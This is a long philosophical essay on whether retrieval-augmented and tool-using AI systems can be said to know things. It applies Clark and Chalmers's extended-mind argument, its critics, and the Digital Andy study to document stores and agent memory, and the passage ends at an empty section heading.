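# Extended and distributed knowledge in AI systems that use retrieval and tools

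## The parts of a tool-using AI system, and what it takes to know something

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to continue a piece of writing by training on a very large body of text. It stores what it learned in its weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed once training ends. Most people now use these models through assistants on phones and company websites, which connect a model to search engines, databases, calculators and files of saved notes. These tools let the model answer questions it could not answer from its weights alone. It is an open question whether the assistant then knows the answer or has only passed it on, and which part of the system knows it, if any does.

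The question belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, and two existing ideas are relevant to it. *Extended knowledge* is knowledge that a subject has partly because of an outside resource that is part of its cognitive system. Some philosophers think a forgetful man's notebook can be part of his. *Distributed knowledge*, a term from logic, is whatever follows from the combined knowledge of a group's members. Applying either idea to software requires being careful about what the software's parts are.

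The *bare model* is the trained network alone, answering without tools, stored documents or retrieved text. The *deployed system* is the product a user meets. It includes the model, its stores, tools, instructions and filters, and the *orchestrating software*, an ordinary program that passes text between them. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, call that program the harness, and define an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. People often use "the AI" to mean either the bare model or the deployed system. The cognitive scientist Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, uses arithmetic to show why this is a problem. If a calculator did the sums, then "language models can do arithmetic" is at best an incomplete claim, and anyone choosing a maths tutor needs to find out which of the two systems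 gives the reliable answers. "The AI knows" is incomplete in the same way, because it doesn't specify which system has the knowledge.

### One question, from query to citation

A visitor asks a museum's assistant when the museum closes on Thursday. The model alone would answer 5 pm, because its training text included old visitor information. The museum now stays open later, and its current web page lists 8 pm. The assistant answers 8 pm and links to the page.

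Engineers call the technique behind this answer *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. Software fetches passages from a store and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Van Duijn and colleagues divide the process into seven stages, five of which are finished before the model starts its answer.

Before the visitor arrives, software converts the museum's pages to plain text and cuts them into chunks. The textbook suggests chunks of 300 to 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) with an overlap of 10 to 15%, so that a sentence near a cut keeps some of its context. For each chunk, the software stores an index of the words, for exact matching, and an *embedding*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate neural network computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The result is a *retrieval store*, a searchable collection of documents outside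 the language model's weights.

The software then sends a query. It may use the visitor's words unchanged or have a model reword them, for example as "museum opening hours Thursday". In another method, a model guesses the answer, and the software searches for passages that resemble the guess. Here the model would probably guess "The museum closes at 5 pm on Thursday". That is false, but it could still lead to the right page, because pages about closing times resemble it.

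Keyword search gives rare words more weight. In the classic formula, a word's weight grows with log(N/n), where N is the number of chunks and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose that 900 of the museum's 1,000 chunks contain "museum" and 10 contain "Thursday". With natural logarithms, the weights are about 0.1 for "museum" and 4.6 for "Thursday", so "Thursday" affects the score far more. Search by meaning instead compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the query (q) and the chunk (d). The score is the cosine of the angle between them, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), which reaches 1 when they point the same way. Both scores measure how closely a chunk resembles the query, not whether the chunk is true, so an opening-hours page from 2019 can score as well as today's.

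Many systems run both kinds of search and pass the best hundred or so candidates to a slower model that improves their order. The software then takes perhaps six to twelve passages from the top of the list, drops duplicates, gives priority to recent sources if it was designed carefully, and pastes the passages into the *context* with their addresses and dates. The context is all the text the model can read while it produces an answer, including the operator's instructions and the conversation so far. The model then writes "8 pm" with a link that the visitor can check, though a cited page isn't always where the answer came from.

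So the model had two sources for one fact, and they disagreed. *Parametric memory* is the information in the weights, which van Duijn and colleagues describe as a frozen snapshot that only further training can change. They compare the context to working memory. Whatever the software placed there is lost when the conversation ends, unless something saves it. Models also handle information differently in the two places. According to the textbook, Berglund and colleagues found in 2024 that models that learned "A is B" in training often failed to infer "B is A". For example, a model could name a celebrity's parent but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. Models made the reverse inference without difficulty when the facts were in the context.

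### Who starts the search, and what replies

In the simplest design, the orchestrating software runs a search for every question and puts the passages in the context before the model begins. In other designs, the model asks for a search by writing a short structured request with the name of a tool and the words to look for. The software recognises the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues writing. Self-RAG, a method from Asai and colleagues, trains a model to write a special marker when its draft answer is uncertain, and the software searches whenever the marker appears. Newer agents can search several times, rewording the query when the first results look poor.

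The choice of design can determine whether the museum's visitor gets the right answer. If the software searches on every question, the current page has a good chance of reaching the context, however firmly training fixed 5 pm in the weights. If the model has to request a search, the visitor gets 8 pm only when the model writes the request, and a confident wrong answer in the weights makes that less likely. The right answer then depends on how well the model can detect what information it lacks.

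A tool call can also go to *agent memory*, a store that the agent itself writes to and later reads from. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates memory that serves the user (facts, goals and preferences) from memory of the agent's own experience, such as methods that worked on earlier tasks. In the survey's example, an agent plans a two-day trip to Tokyo, then saves the user's preference for trains with few transfers and the itinerary the user accepted. The museum's assistant might save a note, "closes 8 pm Thursday", after its first search. A week later it could answer from the note without opening the page, but the answer would be wrong if the hours had changed and only the page had been updated.

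A calculator, by contrast, works out an answer that may never have been written down. If the visitor asks how many minutes are left at 5:40 pm, the tool computes 140. A tool-using system may also include a second model. Commonly, a planning model hands a task to another model, which operates the tool and sends back a summary of the result. The planner never reads the museum's page itself, so any error in the summary is passed on to it. A single model may also have to rely on summaries during a long task, because its context has a limited size and the software may summarize earlier tool results to save room.

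All of these replies reach a language model largely the same way, as text in its context. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol now gives applications a standard way to connect to files, databases, search engines and calculators. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the recent gain in reliability has come from this surrounding software, without changes to the model itself. They borrow the psychologist Donald Norman's example of a shopping list, which doesn't enlarge anyone's memory but replaces recall with the easier task of recognition. They treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as a design choice that affects performance. They do not make the philosophical claim that the mind itself extends into the environment, and their engineering argument does not depend on it.

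### What knowing requires

Epistemologists usually start from three conditions for knowledge. Someone knows that the museum closes at 8 pm only if it does close then, they believe that it does, and their belief is justified, meaning roughly that they hold it on a proper basis. *The Analysis of Knowledge* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the third condition rules out lucky guesses. If a man flips a coin and feels sure, for no reason, that it will land tails, he doesn't know that it will, even if he turns out to be right.

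The three conditions are not enough even together, as Edmund Gettier argued in 1963. In a later example of the same kind, James looks across a field and sees what seems to be a dog. It is actually a robot that looks exactly like one, but a real dog happens to be lying out of sight a few feet away. James's belief that there is a dog in the field is true and supported by what he sees, but it is true by accident. In another example, Henry drives through a county full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. Philosophers have proposed many repairs to the definition, and none has won wide acceptance. They agree much more widely that a repair has to rule out luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes several philosophers to this effect, including Marshall Swain, who wrote that "Lucky guesses do not constitute factual knowledge". For most purposes,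 knowledge can be roughly defined as true belief whose connection to the truth is not a matter of luck.

Such cases can easily arise in the museum example. As with the robot dog, the search might return the page of a different museum with the same name that also happens to close at 8 pm on Thursdays. As with the real barn among the fakes, the store might hold nine out-of-date copies of the opening-hours page and one current copy, which the search narrowly ranks first. The visitor gets a true answer both times. Engineers meet the same problem in testing. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a system may retrieve irrelevant documents and still guess correctly, or retrieve perfect evidence and fail to use it, so they want separate scores for the search and the answer.

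Philosophers also disagree about what makes a basis proper. Reliabilists ask whether the process that produced a belief tends to produce true ones, which a tester could measure for an assistant. Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on states inside the subject, so they would first have to decide what counts as inside a system whose model, page index and search tool may run on different machines. There may also be a weak sense of "know" that requires only true belief. A teacher who asks how many pupils know the capital of Austria just counts the ones who answer "Vienna". Much casual talk about what an AI knows probably uses "know" in this sense, and the luck described in the last paragraph would not matter to it.

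A person can believe something without having it in mind. *Belief* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous but rarely has the thought. The rest of the time he has the belief only *dispositionally*. On a common picture, a representation of it is stored in his memory, ready for use. This is more than a readiness to form a belief when asked. A visitor at the museum's door who would read the sign if someone raised the question does not yet believe anything about Thursday. The line between having a belief and being ready to form one is not perfectly sharp, though. People seem to believe that there are fewer than 9 planets, fewer than 10, fewer than 11 and so on, and they cannot have stored each belief separately. One proposal is that they believe whatever they can quickly derive from what they have stored, but quickness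 comes in degrees.

Whether language models have beliefs is in dispute. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) denies that they do, on the ground that the process that produces their text is not a form of judgement, even if the text reads like one. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents would count as having beliefs on a wide range of philosophical accounts. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested a range of models in three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments. In each field they used 500 cases and put 16 differently framed questions and decisions about each case to the models. From some of a model's answers they inferred a single number, its degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions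 put outcomes in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, while those for weaker models were much less accurate. This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to highly capable models helps to predict what they do, but it doesn't settle whether they have beliefs if belief takes more than predictable behaviour. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether the models really believe anything. We can also ask about knowledge without settling that: if these systems have states that work enough like beliefs, whose states are they, and do they amount to knowledge?

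### Four candidates for the knower

A model, a context window, a retrieval system and a database may together produce one smooth conversation. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), a paper about machine consciousness, objects that people ask what "it" thinks or feels without settling what "it" refers to. The same objection applies to asking what "it" knows. At the museum, "it" could mean the bare model, the model with its present context, the deployed system, or the organisation that runs the system.

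The bare model does not know when the museum closes. Any belief-like state it has favours 5 pm, which is false, and the conversation does not correct that state because it does not change the weights.

The model with its present context does much better, because that context includes the current page, and it answers 8 pm. Since the weights favour 5 pm, this answer is good evidence that the page made the difference. If the weights and the page had agreed, the answer would not have shown which of them produced it. Chalmers argues that what people talk to is best understood as something like this, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Smolin and Wilder offer some support for distinguishing it from the bare model. They let a model reason about a case, split the run into separate branches partway through, and compared the degrees of belief in each. These shifted meaningfully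 as the reasoning went on, so the model with the context of one conversation can hold a belief that the model in general does not. But any knowledge of this sort is short-lived, because when the next visitor starts a new conversation, the context holds no page until the software fetches one again.

Between conversations, the deployed system keeps its store, including the passage that gives 8 pm, and the software to fetch it. If any of the machinery knows the closing time then, the deployed system does. But it also includes the model's weights, which contain 5 pm. If the software searches on every question, the system is at least disposed to answer 8 pm. If the model has to ask for the search, the system may answer 8 pm to one visitor and 5 pm to another, and it becomes hard to say what it believes. It is also unclear what counts as part of the system. Trott asks whether every web page that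 a search engine covers is included, and leans towards counting the model, its tool calls and at least the pages it opened for the operation in question. On that view, a page on the museum's live site with no copy in the store becomes part of the system only when the assistant opens it.

An organisation can know something that its AI system does not. Suppose the museum runs its own assistant. The museum's staff set the hours, so the museum knows that it closes at 8 pm even when the search tool is down and the assistant answers 5 pm. Now suppose that on Wednesday the director decides to close at 6 pm that Thursday for a private event, and nobody edits the page. The museum knows that it will close at 6 pm, but the assistant still answers 8 pm, with a link. Neither the model with its context nor the deployed system knows the closing time any longer, although nothing inside either of them has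 changed. If an outside company runs the assistant, along with those of two hundred other museums, perhaps nobody at the company has ever read the page. In that case, the company knows when this museum closes only if the information in its software counts as the company's knowledge.

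## When an outside store counts as part of a mind

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) started a continuing argument among philosophers about whether a person's notebook can be part of that person's mind. The article begins with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps and can rotate a shape either in imagination or by pressing a button. It cites David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated that rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including 200 to choose the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit, so pressing it replaces some of the mental rotation they would otherwise do.

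Suppose that a future player has a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would probably count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. But the implant does the same computation as the button and the screen, and the only difference Clark and Chalmers see is that it sits inside the skull. They conclude that when a part of the world does a job we would readily call cognitive if it happened in a person's head, that part belongs to the person's cognitive process for as long as it does the job. Clark calls this rule the *parity principle* in *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics.

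### Otto and Inga

Clark and Chalmers extend their argument from processes, such as rotating a shape, to beliefs, which are states that can last for years. They describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed this dispositionally before she thought of it, because it was stored in her memory. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks things up when he needs them. He reads in the notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto also believed it before he looked.

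Their argument comes down to three premises:

1. What makes something a belief is the role it plays in guiding a person's reasoning and action.
2. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the role for him that Inga's stored memory plays for her.
3. It makes no difference whether the thing that plays this role is inside or outside the skin.

If all three are true, the entry is one of Otto's beliefs, and his mind includes the notebook.

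The usual response is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about the street after he looks. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and asks why nobody says that Inga believes the address is in her memory, consults it and then forms a belief. We leave that step out for Inga because she simply uses her memory, without any beliefs about it. Otto uses his notebook just as routinely, so an explanation of his behavior that included the step would have to repeat it every time he used the notebook, without explaining anything more.

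### The four conditions

Most books do not play this role for anyone. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case that make it natural to speak of belief:

- **Constant presence.** The notebook is always part of Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when its information would be relevant.
- **Easy access.** He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement.** When he retrieves something from the notebook, he accepts it automatically.
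- **Past endorsement.** He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They were sure that the first three matter, but they called the status of past endorsement "arguable", because a person can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever consciously accepting them. Clark's later list leaves out past endorsement. By that list, Otto's notebook still counts, a book on a shelf at home does not, and other people count only in rare cases.

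In a blog post, *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, Aizawa challenges the demand for automatic endorsement with Dotto, a normal person whose recollections of names are always correct but who distrusts them and never relies on them. If endorsement is required, Dotto's memories are, oddly, not part of his mind. Chalmers replied in the comments that the four features were never meant as necessary conditions, or even strictly as sufficient ones. They are indicators, and the word "belief" applies less clearly as a case loses more of them. Daniel Weiskopf answered more directly that Dotto remembers the names but doesn't believe them. That seems right, since a man who refuses to act on a name that comes to mind is hardly convinced of it. But Aizawa pointed out that if trust matters to belief and not to memory, the conditions don't determine when a notebook is part of someone's *memory*, which was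 half of the original comparison.

### Objections, premise by premise

Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, accepts that the notebook and Inga's memory have the same status but draws the opposite conclusion. Her most interesting reason concerns introspection. People seem to have a way of finding out what they believe that nobody else has. Suppose that Otto has a twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's, and that they share one notebook and trust each other's entries. If the entries are beliefs, the twins share the same beliefs, and Ingo can look up what Otto believes just as Otto does. Ingo has to assume that Otto relies on this notebook, but Otto has to make the same assumption. If somebody replaced Otto's notebook for an hour with a copy that said 51st Street, he would consult it and be wrong about his own standing belief.

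Gertler concludes that only the thoughts and feelings a person is having now are strictly mental. Stored beliefs are mental in a derivative sense at best, whether they are in the brain or on paper. She therefore denies that playing the role of a stored belief is enough to make something part of the mind, since she doesn't think Inga's stored beliefs are part of Inga's mind either. Clark answers that private access may be an accident of human biology. His memories would still be his if scientists found a way to tap into them. Clark and Chalmers also object that a self made only of present thoughts would have no continuity from one hour to the next. Gertler compares such thoughts to cars from one factory, which form a unified group because of their common origin, although the factory is not a car. Her position is consistent, but it gives up a lot to exclude a notebook, because it also puts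 nearly everything Inga believes outside Inga's mind.

Experiments in psychology count against the claim that the notebook plays the same role as memory. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert (2004) describes experiments in which people learn a list of married couples, such as John and Sally. They are then told that everyone has divorced and remarried, and that John is now with Mary. People learn the second list significantly more slowly than the first because the old pairs interfere. Someone who writes both lists down doesn't have this problem. Rupert also cites Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower, who asked people to remember pairs of words such as "cow" and "ball". People who made up their own sentence to connect the words did better than those who read a ready-made one, such as "The cow chased the ball". With an open notebook, it would hardly matter who had made up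 the sentence. Rupert ran no notebook experiments, but there is little doubt that they would show these differences from memory.

Clark answers that the role should be understood coarsely. It is enough that Otto typically trusts the information and that it guides his choices and reasoning in roughly the usual ways. A stricter test, he argues, would deny beliefs to an alien whose memory worked like ours but never suffered from interference. This is a fair reply if "belief" is an everyday word for predicting what people will do, although Wikforss argues that even in everyday explanation a state must meet more than the four conditions to count as a belief. The reply works less well as a defence of the 1998 article, in which Clark and Chalmers recommended the wider notion of belief partly because it would be closer to a natural kind and more useful in explanation. Clark later conceded that inner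 and outer mechanisms may have far less in common than a scientific kind requires, but this did not trouble him.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accept that location makes no difference in itself. In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they allowed that cognition could extend beyond the body but denied that anyone had shown that it does. They object to how others reach that conclusion. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They call this mistake the *coupling-constitution fallacy*, which is inferring that something is part of a process because it is closely connected to that process. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract are closely connected to the muscle, but they are not part of it. In the same way, Otto's reliance on his notebook would not show that the notebook is part of his mind.

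Zed Adams (a different philosopher from the other Adams) and Maher reply in *Cognitive Spread* that the charge misdescribes the argument. The argument claims that Otto's body and the notebook together make up a third thing, a cognitive system, not that the notebook becomes part of his body or brain. The notebook belongs to this system because it does the job of something we already accept as part of a mind. That answers the charge of a simple fallacy, though *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited* (2012) maintains that even the simplest form of the mistake is still common in the literature. Adams and Maher also admit that a question remains. A bungee jumper and the cord form a tightly coupled system too, but none of the jumper's thinking takes place in the cord, so something has to distinguish the notebook from the cord.

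Adams and Aizawa propose that a cognitive process must involve *non-derived content*, meaning representations that do not get their meaning from convention. The ink marks "53rd Street" mean what they do only because readers of English use them that way, whereas Inga's brain states need no such agreement. Clark imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them back later. We would surely count that store as part of a Martian's memory, although its words are as conventional as those in Otto's notebook. Adams and Aizawa say it is unclear how much of a cognitive process must have non-derived content. When Otto reads the entry, his brain supplies plenty of it. The entry is harder to classify while it sits unread in his pocket, and the argument depends most on that case.

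### Using an aid without including it

Rupert accepts all the facts about Otto but describes them differently. According to the hypothesis of *embedded cognition*, thinking depends heavily, and often in surprising ways, on outside aids, but does not include them. For example, a man who wants to speak to his friend, the only other person in a room, can look for something that moves instead of comparing everything he sees with a detailed mental picture of his friend. The room makes his task easier without becoming part of his mind. Rupert compares this to Germany's invasion of Poland, which nobody can fully understand without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, even though that economy was not part of the invasion.

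On Rupert's view, Otto uses his notebook as anyone uses a tool. Both views predict that Otto will walk to 53rd Street, so Rupert prefers the one that requires less revision of what we already think. The tentative fourth condition strengthens his case. Without it, anyone who can ring directory enquiries would believe every listed phone number, an objection called cognitive bloat. But the condition makes what enters the mind depend on a conscious act inside the person's head, so the notebook starts to look like a tool again. Clark and Chalmers could accept this special role for the head, since the parts of a system need not be equal. Clark makes a related point about control. Long-term memory doesn't make decisions either, and few people would exclude it from the mind for that reason.

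Neither side has a decisive argument here. Rupert has the stronger case if the aim is to explain how remembering works, because paper and brains store things so differently. If the aim is to explain Otto's behaviour over months, the case for including the notebook is better, because mentioning it every time would add nothing. Clark says he does not see how to argue further with people whose intuitions differ from his about which parts of the role matter.

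Later defenders, including Richard Menary and John Sutton, try to avoid this dispute by dropping the comparison with memory. They argue that outside resources *complement* the brain and need not resemble it. *Extended Cognition* (2019), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls these second-wave arguments and says their central idea is that in some tasks, brain, body and surroundings are so tightly intertwined that they count as a single system. Long multiplication on paper is an example. Adams and Maher point out that the position of the digits on the page is part of how a person reaches the answer, while someone who writes "2 + 2 = 4" is only recording a result worked out in the head. The paper helps because figures on it, unlike those held in memory, don't fade or interfere with one another. Menary's *Keeping Track With Things* (2018) similarly holds that tools such as maps and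 compasses let people think and perceive more precisely than they otherwise could.

Rupert's memory experiments do not count against the complementary view, which expects such differences. But this view is more vulnerable to the coupling objection. Adams and Maher answered that objection by saying that the notebook does the same job as an accepted part of the mind, and someone who stresses how different the two are cannot easily say that. The complementary view also explains less about belief. Even if a person and a sheet of paper form one system for multiplying, the figures on the paper are not necessarily among the person's beliefs.

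### Why an extended belief may not be knowledge

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right that the entries in Otto's notebook are his beliefs, the entries may not be knowledge, because none of the four conditions requires an entry to be true or to come from a good source. Clark and Chalmers describe a Twin Otto, who long ago wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He meets all four conditions, and they say that he believes the museum is on 51st Street, but he doesn't know it because it is false.

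A true entry can also fall short of knowledge. Suppose Otto once copied a hundred addresses from a guidebook in which the printer had scrambled 95 of them. He accepted each address as he wrote it down, and he has carried and trusted the notebook ever since. The entry for the Museum of Modern Art happens to be one of the five correct ones. Otto's belief about the museum is true and meets every condition, but he is like the man who looks at the one real barn in a county of fakes, because almost all the other addresses in his notebook are wrong.

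A prankster might also copy Otto's handwriting and add what he thinks is a false address for a gallery, unaware that the gallery has just moved there. Otto trusts the entry and arrives at the right door. By Clark's three conditions he has a true belief, but it is true by accident, so he does not know where the gallery is. The fourth condition might exclude this entry, because Otto never accepted it before it went into the notebook. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe entries that someone had tampered with, and leave the question open. Even so, if the prankster tells Otto the address and Otto writes it down himself, all four conditions are met and Otto still doesn't know where the gallery is.

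Kim Sterelny argued that notebooks differ from memory because other people can get at them. Clark, discussing tricksters who might add false entries, replies that if Otto doesn't worry about such entries, perhaps his notebook is as secure as it needs to be. That may be a reasonable test of whether Otto treats the notebook as he would his own memory. But whether the notebook gives him knowledge depends on whether there are tricksters around, even if he doesn't worry about them.

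None of this counts against extended belief as such. If the prankster had lied to Inga and happened to be right, she too would have a belief without knowledge, even though the belief would be in her head. It does show that getting from belief to knowledge takes a further argument, and people easily overlook this. Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, cannot form new memories and uses notes and tattoos instead. Clark writes that these could add to his long-term knowledge as well as his beliefs if they met "a few simple conditions", but those conditions are enough, at most, for the beliefs.

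An obvious further condition is that the store must be reliable. Many philosophers also require that a person reach the truth through their own cognitive abilities, a condition Wheeler examines in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind*. Carter and Kallestrup (2018), in *Extended circularity*, propose that the person must also have endorsed the store's reliability in a way that is itself reliable and not circular. It is hard to see how Otto could do this, because he can't use the notebook to confirm its own reliability and his memory is too poor to check it. Inga faces a similar difficulty, since she could hardly check her memory without relying on it.

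Aizawa's chapter "Extended Cognition, Trust and Glue, and Knowledge" (2018) uses a case about an exam to test Clark's conditions, which are nicknamed "trust and glue". NDPR's *Extended Epistemology* (2018), a review of the book containing the chapter, retells the case. Opie goes to every class, studies hard and scores 92. Otis does no work and gets the same score by secretly reading the answers from notecards. When questioned, Otis says that his cards meet Clark's conditions and are no different from the calculators everyone was allowed to use, but the professor fails him. Aizawa takes this to show that the conditions do not pick out real cognitive capacities, which have to involve non-derived content.

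The example is less decisive than it looks. Otis broke the rules of the exam, which is reason enough to fail him whatever he knew. He also seems to have made the cards for a single occasion, and Clark and Chalmers say they would be much less inclined to credit Otto with a standing belief if he had consulted a guidebook just once. NDPR adds that education has its own norms, so the standard for giving credit may be different elsewhere. A fairer test would let Otis carry and use his cards for years, with the professor's permission. Many people would probably still say that Opie knows the subject and Otis doesn't. They might think that the cards aren't part of Otis's mind, or that knowing a subject takes more than having the right answers available, and we can't determine which from the exam scores.

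## Whether document stores and agent memory meet the Clark–Chalmers conditions

Otto's case is more useful for thinking about an AI system if we compare the language model, with whatever is in its context, to Otto's brain and the store to his notebook. If we compared the whole deployed system to Otto, the store would be part of it by definition, and no philosophical argument would be needed to show that. Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even while the notebook is in his pocket. The corresponding question is whether the museum assistant's model has anything like a belief about Thursday's closing time while the page that gives it is unread in the store.

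In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably fail several of their conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. They allowed that certain files on a person's own computer might qualify. A language model relies on computers more than any person could, but whether a store meets the conditions also depends on how software connects the model to it, which engineers do in several ways.

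### Four ways to connect a store

In the first arrangement, the orchestrating software searches the museum's pages for every question. This meets the constant-presence condition more strictly than Otto's use of his notebook, since he occasionally acts without consulting it. Access is also easy, but only for passages the search ranks highly. A page the search misses is like an entry Otto can't find. The past-endorsement condition isn't met, because other people usually wrote the pages and the model did nothing to put them in the store.

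Suppose the model has to call the search tool itself. Clark and Chalmers discuss the owner of a Filofax, a personal organiser, who often acts without consulting it and sometimes answers relevant questions with "I don't know". They think its contents count less clearly as part of what the owner believes. The museum's assistant does worse when it answers 5 pm from its weights instead of searching, because it doesn't say that it doesn't know.

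Automatic endorsement is also a problem if the tool searches the open web, because a model that automatically accepted every web page would come closer to meeting the condition but would be a worse assistant. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out a similar tension, that people who rely on language models ought to check them because they make mistakes, whereas Otto doesn't check his notebook.

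A memory file that the agent writes comes closest to meeting the past-endorsement condition. The museum assistant's note about Thursday was saved because the model accepted the claim, though nobody can say whether it did so consciously, as the original wording requires. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found that the model writes its own lasting instructions in Cline and Gemini CLI. In Codex CLI, however, a background process extracts memories without the model deciding what to keep. Those entries have a weaker claim to endorsement, like notes that a nurse adds to Otto's notebook after listening to him talk.

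Whether such a file is constantly present depends on how the software loads it. *Memorix* (2026) describes a common setup in which the software loads project rules files into the context in full before the agent starts work. It supplies only the names and descriptions of skills (written instructions for particular kinds of task), and the agent has to request the rest. Ordinary files enter the context only when the agent opens them. A note about the museum's hours could go in any of these places, but would be constantly present only in the rules file.

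In the last arrangement, the software reads the store at every step of the agent's reasoning, for example before each action. It can also act on what it reads by blocking an action the agent has chosen. Endorsement then no longer depends on the model, but it is doubtful that the model is doing the endorsing.

| Arrangement | Constant presence | Easy access | Automatic endorsement | Past endorsement |
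|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software searches a store for every question | Yes | Yes, for passages the search finds | Varies with the model | Usually no |
| Model calls a search tool | Only if it searches when it should | Usually, after a short wait | Varies, and often unwise on the open web | Usually no |
| Agent writes a memory file | Yes if the software loads it, otherwise up to the agent | Yes, while the file is short or well organised | Varies, especially if entries conflict | Yes, if the model chose what to save |
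| Software reads a store at every step | Yes | Yes, if the store is fast | The software can enforce it | Depends on who wrote the entries |

### Digital Andy

Clark himself co-wrote the most detailed study of whether a real system meets the conditions. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) collected 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words in all, and divided the text both into 7,931 paragraphs and into 1,086 longer sections. For each question, an app retrieved the closest 20 paragraphs or 5 sections and passed them to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with an instruction to impersonate Clark. They called the system Digital Andy.

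In one experiment, a model answered 20 questions under four conditions: retrieval of paragraphs, retrieval of sections, no retrieval with ordinary instructions, and no retrieval with instructions to impersonate Clark. Asked "Who is Otto?", the model with no retrieval and ordinary instructions remarked on the Germanic origins of the name. With either kind of retrieval, it correctly described the man with the notebook. When the question was about Clark's cat Lolo, the paragraph search found a relevant passage, but the section search didn't, because the embedding of a long section tends to blur small details. The fact was in the store both times, so the section version failed the condition of easy access.

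Surprisingly, the model impersonating Clark without retrieval also identified Otto, and it explained "wideware", a term from Clark's work that the model with ordinary instructions said it didn't know. GPT-3.5 had evidently learned a good deal about Clark in training, so much of Digital Andy's store was already in the model's weights. Smart and colleagues call this the *redundancy problem*. Otto, by contrast, needs his notebook because the address isn't in his head.

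They answer by varying the original story so that Inga remembers the address but habitually uses a notebook anyway. The notebook guides her as Otto's guides him, and it's hard to see why also remembering the address should matter. Likewise, someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper is using the paper, even if they could have managed without it. But if Inga reads the entry and then relies on her memory instead, her belief doesn't depend on the notebook. The redundancy problem therefore depends on whether the model uses what the app retrieves.

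Smart and colleagues give two reasons to think that the model uses the text it retrieves. It occasionally mentioned "retrieved information" in its answers, despite instructions not to, and its answers differed with and without retrieval. One question concerned the Dark Room Problem, the puzzle of why creatures whose brains minimise surprise don't just stay in a dark room. Without retrieval, the impersonator's answer didn't connect the puzzle to predictive processing, a theory of the brain that is central to Clark's later work. This evidence is fairly thin, since they ran each question once per condition and judged the answers informally. It shows that retrieval affected some answers, but not which ones. A store of unpublished writings would avoid this difficulty, as they note. Another solution would be to alter the store deliberately, for example by changing the street address of Otto's museum,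 and check whether the answer changes.

The *agency problem* is harder. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, but Digital Andy's model doesn't start the retrieval. The app receives the question, searches the store, puts the passages into the prompt, calls the model and displays the answer. Since the process begins and ends with the app, we could just as well describe the model as part of the app's extended system. Smart and colleagues conclude, with some hesitation, that Digital Andy is not an extended system. They add in a footnote that the three of them disagree about the agency problem's importance and implications, and that the article gives the views of Smart, the lead author.

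That disagreement is well founded, because people don't deliberately trigger much of their own remembering. A name may come to mind during a conversation without any effort to recall it, and we still count that memory as part of the mind. A better test might be whether the information arrives in response to what the subject is doing. Smart and colleagues come close to this test in discussing George, who looks things up on Otto's behalf. They allow that Otto's mind might still extend to the stored information if George answers Otto's requests or anticipates his needs. Digital Andy's app does neither, because it searches with the user's question before the model starts work.

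Some newer software is more like George. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (Zhuang, Liu and Ren, 2026) describes a system called MemSidecar that can deliver memories in two ways. The first attaches a condition to a saved note. For example, a note about running tests before deploying a project enters the context when the agent proposes to deploy that project. The second uses a separate agent to predict what the main agent will look up and fetch it in advance. With the first method, the main agent receives the note because of what it is about to do, without requesting it, which is much closer to being reminded than Digital Andy's retrieval was.

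Smart and colleagues look to *active RAG*, in which the model decides whether to search. It estimates how good an unaided answer would be, using the probabilities it assigns to the words of a first attempt. They think this deals with both problems, because the model starts the search and does so only when it can't answer well from its weights alone. Active RAG answers the agency problem best, but it does worse on constant presence. It is the arrangement most likely to leave relevant information unread, because a model that is confidently wrong, as with the museum's old closing time, won't search.

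### Whether the store has to be fast

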